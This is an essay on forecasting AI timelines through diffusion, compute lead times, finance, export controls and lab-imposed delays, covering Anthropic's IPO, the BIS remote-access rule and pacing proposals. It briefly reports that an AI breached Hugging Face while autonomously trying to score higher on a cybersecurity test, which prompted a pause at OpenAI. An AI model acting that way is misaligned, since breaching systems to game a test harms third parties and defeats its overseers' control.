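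New firms could spread AI through the economy even if established firms change nothing. Suppose a company built around AI starts with 1 percent of a market and doubles its share every year. It will have more than half the market within six years. If it doubles its share every six months, it will take less than three. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index found that AI adoption was concentrated in a few places and tasks, as is usual early on, but was happening faster and more intensely than the adoption of twentieth-century technologies.

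The boldest version of this view extends far beyond insurance. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's argument that a vast population of superhuman agents could develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. It also describes Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build. Binder found that the system's capacity could double in weeks. In other economic arguments, the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year once AI can match human abilities.

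Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated research would make AI much better very quickly, but points out that hardly anyone has worked out how hard particular technologies would be to build. It suggests choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and estimating how long they would take to build it. Someone who argues that AI will spread slowly could apply the same method to an ordinary industry. For example, a new AI insurer would still need a licence, capital and customers who trust it, and they could estimate how long each would take to get.

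The opposing case is strongest for work that is done entirely on computers and that a customer can buy from a stranger, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. It is weaker where a rule or a physical process determines how fast things can move. It also depends on AI abilities that the adoption studies of 2026 could not have tested, so those studies neither support nor refute it.

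### Public statistics that would separate the views

The two views make different predictions about what will happen after AI becomes able to do most of an industry's work:

| Public statistic | If diffusion is slow | If AI speeds up its own diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour in exposed industries | Rises gradually, after years of investment | Jumps within a year or two |
| Share of output from new firms | Stays near its past level | Climbs fast, with few employees per firm |
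| Employment by age and exposure | The gap stays mostly among young workers | Experienced workers lose jobs too |
| Firms using AI intensively | Increase slowly, with large firms ahead | Increase soon after each major model release |

The first two rows are the most informative. If output per hour jumped in insurance and accounting but not in industries less exposed to AI, a recession or a change in interest rates would be an unlikely cause. A rising share for new firms would show that AI was spreading without waiting for established companies to reorganise. Employment data are harder to interpret, because greater productivity can increase or reduce the number of jobs in an occupation, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. But employment data are available sooner, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month on a public dashboard.

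GDP is a less reliable test of AI's economic impact than it seems. Real GDP weights goods and services by their prices, so anything AI makes almost free counts for little, however much of it people use. Epoch AI notes that full automation could even coincide with a fall in measured growth. A forecast defined by GDP could therefore miss a transformation that was obvious to people living through it.

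Lab data would be much more useful combined with these statistics. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is a promising way to identify its effects, but warn that firms choose whether to adopt. A lab could get around this by offering a new product early, or at a discount, to randomly selected firms. With the firms' consent, a statistical agency could then compare the payrolls and sales of selected and unselected firms over the next two years. The comparison would still exaggerate the benefit to the economy if the selected firms took customers from the others, so the agency would need to follow whole local markets as well as individual firms.

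## Chips, power, finance and law

An AI company depends on others for chips, electricity, money and legal permission. It knows what it has ordered, when suppliers have promised to deliver, what it owes and how much cash it has. Chipmakers, utilities, lenders and governments hold the rest of the information.

| Constraint | What a lab knows | Who knows the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Its own orders and delivery dates | Chip designers, manufacturers and memory suppliers |
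| Power | Its contracts and building schedules | Utilities, equipment makers and permitting agencies |
| Finance | Its cash, leases and spending plans | Lenders, shareholders and the large technology companies |
| Law | How much a given rule would slow it down | Governments, legislatures and courts |
| Its own pauses | Nearly everything | Competitors and officials who might change its mind |

### Why larger projects take longer

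Epoch AI expects computing power to grow more slowly as AI projects get bigger, because lead times (the time from planning a new model to releasing it) get longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but a project thousands of times larger may need a new data centre, a power plant and eventually a new chip factory.

| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
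|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Returns are too uncertain for investors to shorten the process by paying for everything at once. Epoch AI thinks they will fund perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next increase. Investors therefore wait longer between decisions when each project takes longer.

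In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that pace, some company would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. But the best guess in the analysis is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, and these longer lead times move the date to around 2035.

A rough calculation reproduces the five-year delay. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale (log₁₀ 2.2 ≈ 0.34), so each 2.2-fold increase takes four months longer than the one before. Five of them raise $15 billion to about $770 billion. They would take five years on the old trend, but with the added delays they take about 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.7 years, or about ten years in total.

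The result depends heavily on the one-year figure, which Epoch AI does not use consistently. Elsewhere in the analysis the figure is eight months, and four months is plausible. The same rough calculation gives a delay of about three and a half years if the figure is eight months, and less than two years if it is four.

Build times also vary widely between projects. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, when one to two years would have been normal. Meta's Hyperion site should take four to five years. A lab knows how long its own project is scheduled to take, but unexpected problems can still delay it.

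### Comparing the forecast with 2026

Spending in 2026 shows no clear sign of the slowdown. In *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, Morales (2026) reported in July that the largest technology companies would spend another $745 billion that year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If the two figures cover the same companies, spending in 2026 would be about 1.8 times the 2025 level, a little below the 2.2 times in the OpenAI trend. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling every year.

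A lab can grow faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of the industry's chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year. If that spending kept quadrupling every year while the technology companies' investment grew 1.8 times a year, it would exceed all of their investment in less than four years. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic mostly rents what those companies build, but its growth clearly has to slow before long towards the industry's rate, which can't be predicted from Anthropic's own records.

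The companies have also committed money before seeing what earlier projects earn, which counts against the step-by-step investment that Epoch AI assumes. By the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg tally reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet's commitments alone exceeded $1 trillion, nearly eight times their level a year earlier. Ordering far in advance removes the wait between projects, though it doesn't make construction faster.

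Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, especially when prices rise. Memory chips, which are missing from the list of constraints above, ran short in 2026. If the shortage raised the price of an AI server by, say, 20 percent, 1.8 times the spending would buy only 1.5 times the computing power. A lab can see the higher price on its invoices, but the memory suppliers know how much they will produce next year and which customers they have promised it to.

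Power is a more local problem. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts when Epoch AI described it as the largest AI supercomputer, and a site with ten times as many chips needs more than a gigawatt. The largest US power plants have taken two to six years to build. The table's estimate of two to three years assumes that demand from AI companies will overcome some of the usual obstacles, so it could easily be too low. Politics may add delays. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, notes that lawmakers who campaigned against data centres are about to take control of Congress.

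Construction delays matter more to forecasters who expect a SAR later. A data centre that opens in 2027 was generally under construction in 2026, so projects that companies have yet to start matter little to a forecast of a SAR in 2027. Forecasting one in the mid-2030s requires predicting several rounds of construction that no lab has ordered. The slowdown could also reach training later than it reaches the total stock of compute, because labs can give training a larger share of their chips. In 2025 Epoch AI thought labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years this way. They should be running out of chips to reallocate around now, and each lab knows how many it has left.

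### Commitments of $3 trillion

The technology companies' spending commitments are unusually public because they appear in reports to shareholders, but they are hard to turn into a forecast of computing power. Stanciuc puts future leases at $1.3 trillion of the total committed and other orders at $1.9 trillion. Some leases run for 30 years, so a $30 billion lease may mean spending only $1 billion a year. Companies also report their figures differently, and some of the money isn't for data centres.

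The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than they take in. Oracle's free cash flow turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again in 2028. To cover the gap, companies must use their savings, borrow or sell shares. Lenders and shareholders therefore have more influence over AI progress than they did when these companies could pay for data centres out of profits. The research firm Gartner has warned that much of the investment may never pay off.

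### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 tested how willing investors were to keep paying. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion, according to Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*. The price then moved sharply:

| Date | Price per share |
|---|---|
| Offer | $83 |
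| 19 November, first trades | Over $111 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 20 November, close | About $89 |
| 24 November | Below $83 |
| 30 November, early trading | $98.85 |

Terrats (2026) says in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* that the first two weeks of trading are the wrong way to judge the sale. They are an even worse way to judge AI progress, since Anthropic's share price fell by a quarter between 19 and 24 November without a matching decline in its models.

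Much of the movement in Anthropic's share price had causes outside the company. *Anthropic's $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) reports that on 20 November Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent, Nvidia's about 14 percent and those of its competitor AMD about 13 percent. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, and there were reports of an accounting investigation. Even complete access to Anthropic's records would not have helped anyone predict these events.

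The share price fall that *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reported on 24 November did not reduce the $81.3 billion Anthropic had already raised. At the third quarter's rate, that money would pay for about two years of compute and infrastructure. If spending kept quadrupling annually, it would last less than eleven months. Revenue would make the money last longer, but other costs would use some of it. A low share price matters when the company next needs money, because it would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount. Raising another $40 billion would take 400 million new shares at $100 each, but 500 million at $80.

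Phillips looked at six of the biggest technology listings, from Facebook's onward, and found that five were trading below their first-day closing price six months later. Six cases give only a rough idea of the risk, but they are about as useful for estimating it as anything in a lab's files.

### How a funding shock would reach compute

Long lead times delay the effects of a funding shock. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute at the end of 2026, doubles its stock every year and must order new capacity two years ahead (the numbers are invented). It has already ordered what will arrive in 2027 and 2028. During 2027 it plans to order 400 units for 2029, but nervous lenders will finance only 200, so its compute doesn't fall short of the plan until 2029.

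| End of year | Original plan | Funding recovers after one year | New capacity stays at 200 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2028 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2029 | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| 2030 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 800 |
| 2031 | 3,200 | 2,400 | 1,000 |

For two years the company's stock of compute is the same as it would have been without the shock. At the end of 2029 it has 600 units whether or not funding has recovered, and only from its new orders can one tell which has happened. If funding recovers, the company ends up about five months behind its plan. If new capacity instead stays at 200 units a year, the company is about 20 months behind by the end of 2031, and the delay is still growing.

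AI progress would slow less than compute growth, because better algorithms also contribute. The company could protect its research for a while by shifting chips from customers to research, though it would lose revenue just when it needed money. Its managers probably know whether they would put research or revenue first, but they don't know when lenders will lose confidence.

Forecasters who rely on public information can follow new orders, leases and borrowing in technology companies' quarterly reports. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, it must publish these reports too, so outsiders will learn some of its private financial information within months.

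### The rule on remote access to chips

Governments can change the supply of compute much faster than builders can. US export controls had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced a rule aimed at stopping companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later.

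Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100 chip rates at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one site towards the threshold.

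That is very little for a leading AI company. Running at 30 percent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would need about ten months to complete the estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The company is especially exposed to such a loss because it rents its chips and prefers overseas providers (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026). Its next model, Kimi K4, might be delayed until mid-2027.

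This is a forecast of what would happen under a complete cut-off, and regulators may still grant licences. The delay at another Chinese company, Z.AI, shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of a rule. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One source told The Business Times that American companies' defences against distillation had already delayed the model, and that the new rule could push it into 2027. A forecaster who blamed the rule for the whole delay would overestimate its effect.

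The same rule could help American labs. Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. The wider fall in confidence in AI companies may have contributed to the drop. If the rule frees chips for American labs, they could release their next models slightly sooner, while Moonshot's could be delayed.

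### Why shocks are hard to foresee

Moonshot's managers could have used their private data to work out long ago how much a loss of overseas chips would delay them, but the data gave them hardly any information about how likely the US government was to act. They needed both to forecast their next release. If they had put the probability at 30 percent and the delay at six months, the expected delay would have been 1.8 months, although the actual delay would be either close to zero or at least six months.

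The rule was partly expected. The law firm Wiley calls it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and Morrison Foerster writes that people in the industry generally expected some of its provisions but not others. US controls have tightened since October 2022, though with reversals. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. A forecaster could reasonably have predicted more restrictions without knowing the year, the threshold or the countries.

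Even officials may not know what a rule will contain until shortly before they publish it. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote one rule, so the agency that issued it did not control its contents. Governments can also act against American companies with little warning. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

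Another reason financial shocks are unpredictable is that prices already reflect what most investors expect, so they move mainly when something unexpected happens. If investors knew that a share would fall next month, they would sell it now and it would fall today.

Forecasters can allow for shocks without predicting any particular one. If, to use invented figures, each year brought a 15 percent chance of a shock that delayed AI progress by six months, the chance of at least one in five years would be 56 percent (1 − 0.85⁵). Forecasters should therefore allow for delays in a forecast for 2032 that they can mostly ignore in one for next summer. They have to estimate how often shocks happen from the history of wars, recessions and regulation, because AI companies have kept records for only a few years.

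### What a lab knows about its own plans

A lab can predict its own decisions better than outsiders can. Anthropic was due to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026, and outsiders had no reason to think it hadn't. On 30 November, Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the run by at least six weeks, until January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its makers intend. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

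Anyone who forecast a mid-November release for that model would have been at least six weeks too early. One sentence from a well-placed employee would have corrected the error, but better analysis of public benchmarks would not have. The secret was short-lived, and most of the secrets behind Shlegeris's estimate of 2.5 months probably are too.

Labs do not always know their own plans in advance, though. OpenAI also paused training in 2026, after an AI breached the company Hugging Face in an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A month earlier, neither OpenAI's staff nor anyone else could have predicted when that pause would happen.

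### Why six weeks cost only a few days

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect.

The delay is so short because Anthropic's staff can continue their research and experiments with their current models and chips. They lose only six weeks of help from a better model. If that model would have made research 6 percent faster than the current one does, getting it six weeks later sets research back by 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. This is a simplified version of the reasoning, not the project's own calculation, but it gives the right order of magnitude. Researchers can also use the six weeks to improve the training recipe, so the run starts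 later but may produce a better model.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over competitors and still have almost no effect on when AI becomes dangerous.

The estimate covers only the postponed training run. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could slow progress more than postponing the run, because it reduces capabilities research.

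### Waiting before using a new model

A delay that applies to every new model has a larger effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. The table gives median delays from the AI Futures Project's model, which *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses for its estimates of superintelligence.

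| Waiting period | Delay to a SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

Lifland stresses that the figures are highly uncertain and assumes that companies apply the wait to every improvement, starting in January 2027. The delays accumulate because each model is late to help build the next. They remain modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude before a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would delay that level by 84 days only if research stopped completely during each one.

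Amodei hoped in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that pacing could provide an extra year or two. On these estimates, his proposed waiting period would provide a few months. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer, and would prefer companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Timelines that extend past the next year or two therefore depend on which of these policies governments adopt. A lab can lobby for the policy it prefers but can't know which one governments will choose.

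Investors did not seem to object to Anthropic's modest version. The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a large fall would have given other companies a reason not to do the same.

Outsiders still can't tell how much of the delay is real. Archimedes, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Anthropic could answer this with its original training schedule and a log of how it used its chips between November and January. The outside evaluators now working inside the company could check both records without publishing them.
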